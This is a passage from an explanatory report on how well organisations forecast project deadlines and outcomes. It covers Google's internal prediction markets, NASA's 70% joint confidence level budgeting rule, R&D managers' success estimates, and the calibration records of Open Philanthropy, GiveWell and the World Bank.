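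Employees could be betting optimistically on their own projects' deadlines to impress management, or they could sincerely expect to meet them. A project's team members and their friends did tend to bet optimistically, although the estimate for team members alone is too imprecise to rule out chance. New employees were also more optimistic. Many had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may not yet have learned that a deadline can be a goal rather than a forecast.

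The internal market's response to the company's share price is better evidence that the optimism was sincere. After a 2% rise in Google's stock, internal prices for good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 cents, and the effect faded within days. Someone trying to impress management has no obvious reason to try harder on days when the stock is up. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on Google's markets, found that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike, so a market may contain far fewer independent opinions than traders.

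Across all subjects, the optimism shrank over time, from about 21 cents at the start to zero around the beginning of 2007 on the study's straight-line estimate. The study does not report this trend separately for deadlines. Only about a third of all traders returned the next quarter, but those with good past results were more likely to return, and they bet against the optimists.

The improvement may also have been in the traders rather than in the company. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Dan Schwarz, an engineer who launched a second market at Google in 2020, reports the same optimism in that market. A company that starts a market on its deadlines should probably expect inflated prices for several quarters, and should keep a separate record for deadlines so that it can correct those prices.

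An accurate market price can look wrong in hindsight if it prompts managers to act. Google had failed for six consecutive quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders gave the next attempt poor odds. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about the traders' pessimism and said that management had changed its plans for the role. Google made the hire that quarter. The traders' forecast earned a poor Brier score, but it may have been useful because it helped to change the result.

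### Why companies dropped their markets

Google's first prediction market, Prophit, closed for reasons other than poor forecasts. About a fifth of the staff placed bets in its first three years. Its founders had designed it as a trial for a public product, but American gambling law was an obstacle. Google lobbied the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, for permission. By 2010 the financial crisis had made lawmakers wary of new financial products, the project had trouble getting engineers, and most of the founding team was leaving. The last markets paid out in 2011. Bo Cowgill, one of the founders, later wrote that they should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

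Schwarz's experience suggests that this would not have been enough. Before launching the second market, he worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. Engineers there disagreed about which projects would most improve safety, so he built a prototype market in which they forecast the company's safety metrics. A vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share the metrics, but said his division aimed to restrict such information. Schwarz found no manager willing to support the market.

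Schwarz's second Google market, Gleangen, had attracted 15,000 employees by late 2022, but he still struggled to interest managers. Those who forecast demand for data centres accepted that the market would probably improve their accuracy, but they cared more about whether hundreds of people could follow and adjust the forecasts. Schwarz admits he paid too little attention to those needs. In 2022 he ran a contest on large language models, with questions on technical milestones and on when Google would put the models into its products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he concluded that executives would have preferred forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI, which also would not embarrass anyone inside the company.

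Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a clear early measure of a project that was going badly, or they may have already known about the problem, in which case the market mainly spread bad news among the staff. At a listed company, a price that reveals the likely failure of an important project may also count as inside information. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

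Yagudin and colleagues put more weight on the effort of running a market. Someone has to write questions precise enough to settle and useful enough to change a decision, and employees have to spend time trading. The reviewers advise most companies against internal markets and think academics have oversold them, though they are much more confident that companies abandon them than about why. The three companies in the main study were also willing to share their data, which a company with embarrassing results has less reason to do.

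If managers do close markets to avoid bad news, a market is most at risk of closure while it is still a novelty. *Fail Faster*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that bosses find it hard to suppress signals of failure that have become standard, such as cost accounts.

### Betting on a colleague's failure

An employee who holds "late" shares makes money if the project is late, and may be able to delay it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, everyone who bets on success has a reason to help the project, and everyone who bets against it has a reason to hinder it. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

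In the researchers' example with two equally cautious traders, the market makes an unlikely success slightly more likely and a likely success slightly less so. The trader whose belief is nearer to 50% gets a bigger change in probability for the same effort, so tries harder. When success is unlikely, that trader is the optimist. But the model assumes that helping a project takes as much effort as hindering it by the same amount, which is doubtful for a deadline. One engineer can hold up a release by delaying a review, while bringing the release forward usually takes a whole team. The researchers did not measure how often any of this happens.

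Hanson examined the danger that traders would commit sabotage to profit from their bets, in a chapter of a 2006 collection edited by Hahn and Tetlock. He knew of no one who had profited from sabotage through financial markets. The nearest case was an employee of the broker PaineWebber who spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's share price fell, then set off a destructive program in a thousand of its computers. The price did not fall, and he was soon caught. Hanson accepted that a market on one project's deadline is more exposed to sabotage, because many employees could delay the project.

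Google's data give some reassurance. Team members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, tended to bet on success, and made no systematic profit, whereas a saboteur would bet on failure. However, the prizes were small, and an average across many traders could hide a single bad case. The temptation is clearer when more money is at stake. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that in December 2025 a handful of accounts on the public betting site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, and four of them made over $13,000 when it did. Nobody has shown that those traders were insiders, and they were betting on success, but an insider could have bet on a delay just as easily.

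Hanson's main remedy is to limit how much each person can bet against a project. Suppose an engineer's reputation gains $200 in value if the project finishes on time, and the company thinks a $100 stake in success is enough to keep her honest. It can let her spend $50 on a bet that pays $100 if the project is late. She then ends up $150 ahead if it is on time and $50 ahead if it is late, so she still gains $100 more from success. An employee with no stake in the project would need a bonus for its completion before being allowed to bet against it.

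These limits require the company to guess what success is worth to each group of staff, and to stop people from trading through a friend's account. They also restrict bets on a delay, which would correct excessive optimism. If prices for finishing on time are already 24 cents too high, the limits will probably keep them there.

The company could instead bar the project's own team from trading. At Google this might have reduced accuracy only slightly, since programmers in general traded against the biases and earned higher returns. On a secret project, though, the team may be the only people who know anything about it. The company could also let investigators check, after a suspicious delay, who made which trades. That should deter sabotage, but it may also discourage honest employees from trading if they fear what a manager would do with a list of everyone who bet against the project. Keeping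 the prizes small reduces every temptation, but also gives people less reason to take part.

### Markets at AI developers

No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it runs an internal market on its safety milestones. However, this is based on only one web search, which focused on Anthropic, and no searches were made for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or in news archives or research papers. A company could also run such a market without announcing it.

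Anthropic had an internal market as of 2024. Schwarz reports that Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it that summer at a forecasting conference and said that it had a "focus on decision-makers". He doesn't mention any questions about safety goals. Traders in the Waymo prototype did forecast measures of safety, but these concerned how well cars drove, not whether a team would finish by a date.

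AI developers have some of the same reasons as Waymo to restrict information. A market on a security milestone would reveal to every trader how far the company was from being secure, so the company might have to limit it to a few dozen people. Markets at Siemens and Koch worked with about that many. Public forecasting platforms, which have hosted questions about OpenAI's alignment goal, avoid the problem of secrecy inside the company, but most of their forecasters cannot see how the work is going.

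## NASA's 70 per cent confidence rule

NASA, the American space agency, calculates a project's chance of success from the project's own schedule, rather than from employees' bets as a prediction market does. Since 2009 its policy has been to budget large projects so that, by its own calculation, each has a 70% chance of finishing within both its budget and its deadline. Federal auditors publish the results, so outsiders can compare them with the calculation.

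NASA (2012) defines the joint confidence level as the probability that a project will both cost no more than its target and finish no later than its target date. A spacecraft that launches on time but over budget therefore counts as a miss.

### How the calculation works

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) describes the method. The project team starts with a schedule network, which lists the remaining tasks and shows which must finish before others can begin. It then attaches costs to the tasks. Some costs, such as labour, grow with every month of delay, while others, such as materials, do not. The team gives each cost and duration an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic value. It also lists specific risks, such as a failed test, and estimates how likely each one is and how much time or money it would add.

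Software then simulates the project thousands of times. Each run randomly draws costs and durations from the ranges, randomly determines which of the listed risks occur, and produces a total cost and a finish date. The joint confidence level of a given budget and deadline is the share of runs that stay within both.

Suppose a team has to build and test a small satellite. The build has a 60% chance of taking 24 months, and otherwise takes 30. The test has a 20% chance of failing, which would add six months. Labour costs $2 million a month. Parts have a 70% chance of costing $100 million, and otherwise cost $130 million. If these uncertainties are independent, there are six possible combinations of duration and total cost.

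| Finish | Parts cost $100 million | Parts cost $130 million |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $148 million (33.6%) | $178 million (14.4%) |
| 30 months | $160 million (30.8%) | $190 million (13.2%) |
| 36 months | $172 million (5.6%) | $202 million (2.4%) |

If nothing goes wrong, the satellite takes 24 months and costs $148 million, but that plan has a joint confidence level of only 34%. With a deadline of 30 months and a budget of $172 million, the team has a 92% chance of meeting the deadline and a 70% chance of meeting the budget, but only a 64% chance of meeting both. Extending the deadline to 36 months raises the joint confidence level to 70%. The team could instead keep the 30-month deadline and ask for $178 million, which would raise it to 79%. A real simulation likewise produces a curve of budget and deadline combinations that reach 70%, and managers choose one.

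### The working plan and the commitment

NASA introduced the rule in January 2009. It applies to projects with an expected life-cycle cost above $250 million, and to certain programmes whatever they cost. The team does the calculation when NASA decides whether a project may move from preliminary design to final design and construction. NASA later required projects of $1 billion or more to also do the calculation at an earlier decision point.

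The 70% level is a default that senior officials can waive. Bitten (2017) quotes the policy as requiring budgets at 70% "or as approved by the Decision Authority", the official who approves the project. A strict test of calibration would therefore need the confidence level NASA approved for each project, and the audits do not list those levels.

Each project also has two sets of targets. The project manager works to a management agreement, which NASA funds at a confidence level of at least 50%. The agency baseline commitment, NASA's promise to Congress and the White House, is normally set at 70%. Headquarters holds the difference in funding and, Bitten notes, can spend it on other projects that exceed their management agreements. A manager may therefore have only a 50% chance of meeting the management agreement while NASA has a 70% chance of keeping its promise.

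Sharing reserves works best across many similar-sized projects. A very large programme can't count on savings elsewhere to cover its overruns. The NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether 70% was the right level for such programmes. It also found that in 2009 NASA had little reason for choosing 70% other than past practice, although studies in 2012 supported the choice.

### How the projects turned out

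The audits report cost and schedule results separately, and none gives the share of projects with a 70% estimate that met both targets. Their tables allow a rough count of how many met each target.

*The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) lists the original baselines and final development costs of 13 missions with a joint confidence level. The Mars Science Laboratory's original baseline was set in 2006, before the rule existed. Six of the other twelve missions finished at or below their baseline cost. The inspector general's list of projects with a joint confidence level analysis omits three of Prince's small missions and adds the satellite Landsat 8. Six of the ten projects on that list met their baseline cost.

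Both results fall below 70%, and projects should be at least as likely to meet the cost target alone as to meet both cost and date. But the sample is small. If ten projects each had an independent 70% chance of success, six or fewer would succeed about 35% of the time. Some misses were also slight, such as a 2% overrun on a group of satellites that study the Earth's magnetic field. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 large projects went over budget, and costs grew by 53% on average.

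NASA's record on dates looks worse. In September 2015 its inspector general listed twelve projects that had a joint confidence level and were still in development, with their expected launch or completion dates. *NASA* (2026), the latest annual assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives the year each one finished. Five finished in the expected year and seven finished later. The Space Launch System, NASA's moon rocket, was due in 2018 and flew in 2022.

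If twelve independent projects each had a 70% chance of success, five or fewer would succeed only about 4% of the time. These projects were not independent, because the moon rocket and its ground systems completed development with the same flight. However, the count favours NASA because it excludes delays within a calendar year and uses dates that NASA had already revised for two projects, including the James Webb Space Telescope.

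GAO's 2026 assessment covers 18 projects in development, four of which had finished. The IMAP probe launched three months early and $22 million under its development budget. The Orion crew capsule, a radar satellite built with India (NISAR) and a quiet supersonic aircraft finished 2.8 to 3.8 years late, with development costs 47% to 64% above their original baselines. One of the four therefore succeeded, but badly delayed projects stay on GAO's list for longer, so the list contains more of them than a random sample would.

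Ten of the 14 unfinished projects show no delay or overrun. That is weak evidence of good forecasting, because problems rarely appear in a project's first year of development. One of the ten is an electric aircraft project that NASA has cancelled.

### More reserve or better forecasts

Studies disagree about whether the rule has made NASA's estimates more accurate. *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* (Lang, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) found that costs and schedules grew less from the initial baseline after NASA began requiring probabilistic estimates. Prince found no such improvement. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0% on missions with a joint confidence level and 27.5% on missions without one, and schedules grew by 29.1% and 27.7% respectively.

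The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured growth from different starting points. Prince used the project team's own estimate at the preliminary design review, whereas the agency's commitment also includes reserves. In Prince's tables, costs for one group of 13 missions grew by an average of 20.4% from the team's estimate but only 4.5% from the commitment.

NASA therefore seems to have improved its record mainly by allowing more room for error. Similarly, Buehler's students met their deadlines despite missing their own predictions. Prince's comparison included only 13 missions with the analysis, and their results varied widely, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the teams' estimates. He also reports anecdotal evidence that the calculation improves project management and decisions.

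### Counting projects with a new baseline

If a project's development costs look likely to grow by 15%, or a major milestone looks likely to slip by six months, NASA must notify Congress. At 30% cost growth, NASA must set a new baseline and Congress must reauthorise the project. The project team also calculates a new joint confidence level.

A project can then miss its original commitment by a wide margin and still appear to be on budget. The inspector general's table of results lists the Mars Science Laboratory as 3% over its revised development budget, but it finished 83% over its 2006 baseline of $969 million. GAO avoids this problem in its cumulative figures by always starting from the original baseline.

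A new baseline should be easier to forecast, since much of the work is done and the team knows what went wrong. The 2026 assessment includes four projects with new baselines. The costs below cover each project's whole life.

| Project | Original commitment | New baseline | Latest result or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic aircraft | January 2022, $582 million | October 2024, $839 million | October 2025, $902 million |
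| NISAR | September 2022, $867 million | October 2024, $1,118 million | July 2025, $1,174 million |
| Orion | April 2023, $11.3 billion | May 2024, $13.8 billion | April 2026, $14.8 billion |
| Solar electric thrusters | December 2024, $336 million | October 2028, $382 million | January 2029, $402 million |

All four also missed their new dates, or expected to, and on these figures they exceeded their new budgets, though NASA had yet to finalise a lower cost estimate for the aircraft. Three older projects in the 2015 audit did better on cost, finishing development no more than 3% over their revised budgets. A revised date deserves more trust than the original, but a project that has slipped once may well slip again.

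GAO's method can also make a project look later than it is. NASA moved its commitment for the Roman space telescope from October 2026 to May 2027, so GAO recorded a delay of 0.6 years. According to the same report, the team was aiming to launch in August 2026, two months ahead of the original date.

### How a few projects drive the total

Development costs for the 18 projects in the 2026 assessment are $4.7 billion above their original baselines, an overrun of 16%. Orion accounts for $3.5 billion of that. The overrun on the other 17 is about 6%.

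GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 projects that had finished development since 2009 or were close to finishing. Thirty kept their cost growth below 15%, a looser standard than meeting the baseline. Three projects in Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the moon, accounted for nearly $7 billion of overruns, almost half the total. In GAO's podcast *Our 2025 Assessment of NASA's Major Projects* (2025), a GAO director instead attributes the nearly $7 billion to five Artemis projects and $8.1 billion to the other 48 projects.

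NASA's total cost overrun can fall sharply without any project improving. According to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), cumulative overruns dropped from $7.6 billion to $4.4 billion in a year, mainly because the moon rocket and its ground systems left the list. Orion's departure will cause another drop. The total measures overspending, but a test of calibration has to count projects, giving Orion and a small satellite equal weight.

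### Why a calculated probability can be wrong

The simulation includes only the risks that the team puts into it. If the team in the satellite example forgot to include the failed test, a deadline of 30 months and a budget of $160 million would appear to have a joint confidence level of 70%, when the true figure is 64%.

The initial analysis for NASA's OCO-2 satellite included no launch vehicle risks, an omission that proved important. OCO-2 replaced a satellite that NASA lost in 2009 when its Taurus XL rocket failed. NASA planned to launch the replacement on the same type of rocket, which had failed twice in eight launches. Another satellite, Glory, was due to fly on a Taurus XL first. Glory's rocket failed in March 2011, so NASA had to move OCO-2 to a different rocket. OCO-2's life-cycle cost rose from $350 million to $468 million, and it launched 17 months late.

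Two failures in eight launches suggest a 25% chance that Glory's rocket would fail. If such a failure was enough to make OCO-2 miss its targets, a 70% estimate that left out that risk should have been about 52% (0.7 × 0.75). Eight launches are a small sample, but using them was better than leaving the risk out, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

The simulation can also underestimate how often delays occur together. Suppose a project has ten sequential tasks, each with a standard deviation of one month. If the delays are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 months, and a reserve of 1.7 months beyond the average gives about a 70% chance of finishing on time, assuming a normal distribution. But the same tired team or late supplier may slow several tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two tasks, the total's standard deviation rises to 6.1 months, and the same reserve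 gives a 61% chance. A reserve that gives a 90% chance when delays are independent would give 75% with this correlation.

NASA's teams must enter such correlations into their models, but often have little data to base them on. Delays can also spread between projects. An Artemis mission needs a rocket, a capsule and ground systems, plus a lander if it is going to land, so it can't fly until the last of these is ready.

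Changes in funding and staffing are even harder to model. The NASA Office of Inspector General examined 14 common causes of overruns and delays, and judged that the joint confidence level significantly helped with only three. It found that the method had no effect on unstable annual funding, although NASA's managers disagreed. In 2025 the White House proposed cancelling 19 of the 36 major projects that GAO reviewed, and NASA lost about 22% of its civil servants. Congress largely kept the funding, but 25 projects reported effects from the staff cuts. A team estimating five years earlier could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to these events.

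### Optimism or deliberate understatement

A low estimate may be an honest mistake or a way to win approval, and NASA's records contain evidence of optimism. Managers of LADEE, a small lunar orbiter, struggled to list all the risks because team members overestimated the chance that their own part would succeed. An independent estimate that drew on risks from earlier projects added $27 million and eight months. The team behind ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice sheets, chose not to rely on its review board's data on past overruns. Like Kahneman's textbook team, it preferred the inside view, and the mission's baseline cost later rose from about $860 million to $1.1 billion.

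The NASA Office of Inspector General found that several other projects used the analysis to validate an existing cost estimate, and set their confidence levels to fit it instead of calculating what a 70% chance would cost. On an upgrade to NASA's satellite communications network, managers believed that the working plan should stay close to their first estimate. The project overran by $346 million and 27 months. The managers may have sincerely believed the first estimate, but if they adjusted the calculation to match it, the calculation could not correct it.

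Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has made the best-known case that promoters understate costs on purpose. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learned. They took errors that persisted in one direction and helped projects win approval as a sign of lying.

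Critics such as Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) reply that nobody's intentions can be inferred from a pattern of overruns. They also object to measuring from an early estimate, because a project's scope often changes afterwards and the final cost is then for something different. Flyvbjerg's side answers that the estimate at approval is the right starting point, since officials rely on it when they decide to build.

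The evidence from students and finance chiefs supports the critics' view that low estimates need not be deliberate. Buehler's students were too optimistic even though they had no project to sell, and the finance chiefs barely learned from years of missed forecasts. Persistent optimism therefore doesn't prove deceit, though deceit remains possible where an organisation gains from a low figure. Flyvbjerg's remedy, which corrects an estimate using the overruns of similar past projects, can be applied without knowing whether the estimate was deliberately low.

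Showing intent would require evidence of how a team arrived at its number. NASA's software did not record changes to the inputs, so a review board could not see whether a team had lowered the risks it entered until the result looked acceptable. The inspector general recommended adding a log of these changes and requiring review boards to examine it. NASA accepted the audit's seven other recommendations but rejected that one, offering to look at other software features instead.

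## Research managers and funders forecasting project success

NASA's engineers can list most of the steps between a design and a launch, but researchers often can't do this for their own work because they don't yet know whether an idea will succeed. Many AI safety milestones have the same problem. For example, a developer that promises a reliable way to detect deception in its models is predicting that it will find one, as well as when.

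### Managers' estimates of technical success

Companies choosing between research projects often ask managers to estimate each project's probability of technical success. This is the chance that the work will achieve its technical aim, whether or not anyone buys the product.

Suppose a project would cost $4 million and earn $20 million if the technology worked and the product sold. A manager puts the chance of technical success at 60%, and the chance that a working product sells at 50%. The expected earnings are 0.6 × 0.5 × $20 million = $6 million, which is $2 million more than the cost. If the true chance of technical success is 40%, the expected earnings only equal the cost.

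Managers' first estimates may be too poor for this calculation. Meadows and Marquis, in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, studied 144 product development projects in five commercial laboratories. The initial estimates of the probability of technical or commercial success did not usefully distinguish successful projects from unsuccessful ones. One possible reason is that the laboratories had already rejected ideas that looked unpromising. If every approved project has an estimate between 70% and 90%, the differences are too small to help much in predicting which projects will succeed.

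Cost forecasts were not much better. The most accurate initial forecasts explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs, whereas the thesis students' predictions explained about 59% of the variation in their finishing times. Unsuccessful projects also cost more on average and overran their budgets by more, so the calculation above is too favourable even if the probabilities are right. If the project costs $4 million when it pays off but $6 million when it doesn't, its expected cost is $5.4 million, and the expected gain falls from $2 million to $0.6 million.

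Estimates may become more useful once the work is under way. *The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts by R&D project managers* (Souder, 1969) reports an experiment at the research laboratories of Monsanto, an American chemical company. For certain types of project, changes in managers' forecasts over time predicted whether the project would succeed or fail. A project whose estimate has fallen from 80% to 60% may therefore be less likely to succeed than one whose estimate has risen from 40% to 60%.

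If a manager has lowered a project's estimated chance of success to 60%, that figure should in principle already account for the bad news, so the earlier estimates shouldn't help predict the outcome. If projects with falling estimates fail more often than their latest estimates imply, managers are revising too slowly. A laboratory that keeps only its first or latest estimate can't check for this.

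The estimate also depends on who makes it. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* (Rubenstein and Schröder, 1977) divides the process of estimating a probability into four phases: perception, evaluation, transformation and review. For example, a manager may notice that a test has failed, judge how serious the failure is, turn that judgement into a percentage, and reconsider it later. Two managers can differ in any phase. The study found that the probabilities depended on the assessor's relationship to the project and on organisational factors, so a laboratory that wants to correct its managers' estimates may need a separate record for each manager.

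*Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, 1978) was more optimistic, and argued that subjective probabilities at the Swiss company Sandoz allowed a reliable estimate of potential success five to ten years ahead. This needn't contradict the findings from the five laboratories, because a company can forecast its total number of successes without knowing which projects will succeed. If twenty independent projects each have a 30% chance of success, the company should expect six successes, and it will get between four and eight about 78% of the time. A safety plan that depends on one particular result doesn't benefit from this averaging.

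### Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder now called Coefficient Giving, has published much more detail about its forecasts. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical probabilities in early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to the proposal. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another was a 20% chance that by July 2022 researchers would run at least one human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, in which they deliberately infect volunteers.

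In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and marked 743 of them true or false. Of those 743, 382 (51%) came true. The table gives his counts and the success rate calculated from them for each band. Each band includes its upper limit, so a forecast of exactly 80% belongs to the 70–80% band.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Success rate |
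|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Prieto judged the organisation reasonably well calibrated, except for forecasts above 90%. Three of the eight forecasts in that band failed, which is surprising even in such a small sample. If each had a 90% chance of success, three or more would fail about 4% of the time. Combining the top two bands gives a steadier figure for the staff's most confident forecasts, with 39 of 49 (80%) coming true.

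Open Philanthropy's staff were not especially optimistic. Even if every forecast were at the top of its probability band, the average would be 54.5%, three percentage points above the success rate. Buehler's students finished their school tasks on time only about half as often as they expected. The staff were mostly forecasting other people's work, and Buehler's observers weren't overly optimistic about other people's work either.

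The staff's probabilities were somewhat too extreme. Outcomes in the lowest band had an average forecast of 6%, but 11% of them happened, while those in the 70–80% band happened less often than forecast. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Forum post pointed out that small errors in the same direction across several bands add up to evidence of overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a straight line to the ten bands' success rates and found that when the stated probability rose by ten points, the success rate rose by between 7.7 and 10 points. The calculation gave the band with eight forecasts as much weight as the one with 151, so the three failures above 90% probably affected the result too much.

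### Telling likely successes from unlikely ones

The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Miscalibration accounted for only 0.004 of the score, so correcting every band perfectly would have improved it to 0.213. The larger problem was the staff's limited ability to tell likely successes from unlikely ones.

Open Philanthropy's staff were worst at separating more likely outcomes from less likely ones when their forecasts fell between 50% and 80%. Success rates in the three bands covering this range were 64%, 66% and 69%, so an outcome that staff put at 80% was hardly more likely than one they put at 60%. They were better at recognising unlikely outcomes. On Prieto's counts, the 159 forecasts at 30% or below accounted for more than half of the forecasts' total power to distinguish outcomes that happened from those that did not. Developers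 rarely publish safety milestones that they expect to miss, so the confidence they state will usually fall in the 50% to 80% range, where the staff were weakest.

One explanation, which Prieto attributes to his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, is that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. People can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but they need information about each outcome to tell likely ones from unlikely ones. A reader suggested that staff may also have chosen to forecast the things they were most unsure about. Someone forecasting close calls will get a worse score than an equally skilled person with easier questions.

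In slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto noted that the forecasts did not appear to be getting more accurate over time. He also reported that half of the forecasts put at least 60% on what happened, but a quarter did worse than a 50% guess would have.

Forecasts of distant events were about as accurate as forecasts of near ones. Roughly half looked ahead two years or less, and 13% four years or more. Prieto suspects that staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard to predict. Other forecasting records fit this explanation. As the time horizon grew, accuracy fell in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament whose organisers chose the questions, but tended to improve on PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own. An organisation that picks its own milestones may likewise have a good long-range record because it only publishes distant goals that it finds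 easy to predict.

### Forecasters who mark their own work

At Open Philanthropy, the staff member who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true, much as Anthropic judges its own safety goals. Open Philanthropy did this because that staff member was normally the grantee's main contact and the only one who knew what had happened. But Prieto warns that staff may have scored ambiguous outcomes in their own favour, perhaps without realising it.

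Some of the forecasts left plenty of room for judgement. One gave a 70% chance that a project would identify "~100 geographically diverse advocates and groups". A scorer has to decide whether 85 is close enough to 100, and how many regions make a group diverse. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, a decision that was partly the forecaster's own.

If six of the 65 successes in the 70–80% band were really failures scored leniently, the true success rate there would be 63% rather than 69%, and the forecasts would be clearly overconfident. Many more such errors would be needed to explain the staff's Brier score. A forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if it comes true and 0.56 if it doesn't, so each false success at that level lowers the total score by 0.5. About 49 of them would account for the staff's entire advantage over guessing 50%, and that is a quarter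 of all the successes they forecast at above 60%. Mild leniency could therefore make the staff look better calibrated than they were, but it probably can't account for all of their skill.

The missing scores are a bigger problem. By March 2022, 1,345 forecasts had fallen due, but staff had marked only 743 as true or false. Another 487 were overdue for scoring. Staff had set aside the remaining 115 as "not assessed" because the wording was too vague, checking would take too long, a condition in the forecast never arose, or the grant never happened. The overall success rate would be 28% if every unscored forecast had failed and 73% if every one had succeeded.

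Neither extreme is likely, but much smaller differences in how many of the missing forecasts came true would change whether the forecasters look well calibrated. If forecasts were missing from the 70–80% band at the same rate as overall, about 76 more had fallen due in that band. The band's success rate would be 61% if half of those came true, which would be clear overconfidence, and 78% if nine tenths did, which would be almost none.

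The missing scores could bias the published record in either direction. Most of the overdue forecasts concerned active grants, because staff waited until they were considering a renewal to score them. Grants that are candidates for renewal may have gone better than others, so the record may leave out successes. But people may also be slower to score forecasts that have turned out badly. Another 57 forecasts had no end date, so staff could mark them true but never false.

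A third difficulty is that staff choose their own questions, because the proposal form invites them to look through their text for things to predict. A reader suggested that a colleague should read the proposal and choose the questions instead, so that staff would find it harder to avoid the important or difficult ones. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying this, but that an outsider needs a lot of background to ask good questions, grant staff have little time to provide it, and much of it is confidential.

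Staff may also have had a motive to state high probabilities, because each forecast appeared in a document arguing for the grant. A reader suggested this as one explanation for the overconfidence in forecasts above 90%, and Prieto was unsure how much the forecasts influenced decisions. In his slides he worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. As long as staff choose and score their own questions, rewarding good scores would increase the temptation to pick easy ones.

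Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions to test and refine their judgement. It does not appear to have published another accuracy review since 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overdue forecasts changed the results.

### A similar record at GiveWell

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants to them, found much the same pattern in its own forecasts. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Researchers slightly overestimated the chances of events they considered more likely than not, and slightly underestimated the chances of events they considered unlikely. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

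GiveWell found that both it and the organisations it works with were optimistic about timing. In January 2022 it recommended a grant for water dispensers run by the charity Evidence Action. Its researchers gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then they had too little new data to update the estimate. GiveWell plans to check the prediction when it finishes the update.

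That is a sensible way to learn whether the programme was cost-effective, but it removes the date from the forecast. If the new estimate eventually passes the threshold, the result will count as a success only if the scorer ignores the deadline, because the researchers had not produced the estimate by April 2023. An organisation that counts late results as successes can look well calibrated about what its projects achieve while still being too optimistic about how long they take.

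The first results are also more likely to come from projects that ran on time. GiveWell had results for 30% of its forecasts, and the projects behind the other 70% may include many of the slow ones. Anyone judging a recent set of dated goals has to allow for this, because goals met early are recorded before those still running late.

### Staff ratings and independent ratings at the World Bank

When a development project financed by the World Bank closes, the staff member who supervised it writes or oversees a completion report that rates the result. The Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's internal watchdog, then reviews the report and gives its own final rating. Researchers can therefore compare how staff rated their projects with how a less involved judge rated them.

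*World Bank monitoring weak* (Bretton Woods Project, 2008) reports that evaluators found significant differences between the World Bank's ratings of itself and their own, and warned it against over-optimism. They feared that the Bank would be slow to notice and rescue projects in trouble. Yet the evaluators rated 80% of projects at least moderately satisfactory, which met the Bank's target. An organisation can therefore meet its overall target even when its staff rate individual projects unreliably.

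Staff also rate projects during the work, when the Bank can still act on a warning. *Predicting World Bank project outcome ratings*, by Geli, Kraay and Nobakht, compared these ratings with statistical models that used only characteristics observed early in a project's life. The models predicted the evaluators' final ratings better than the staff did. This is unusually direct evidence for the outside view, because the staff had the advantage of watching the projects unfold.

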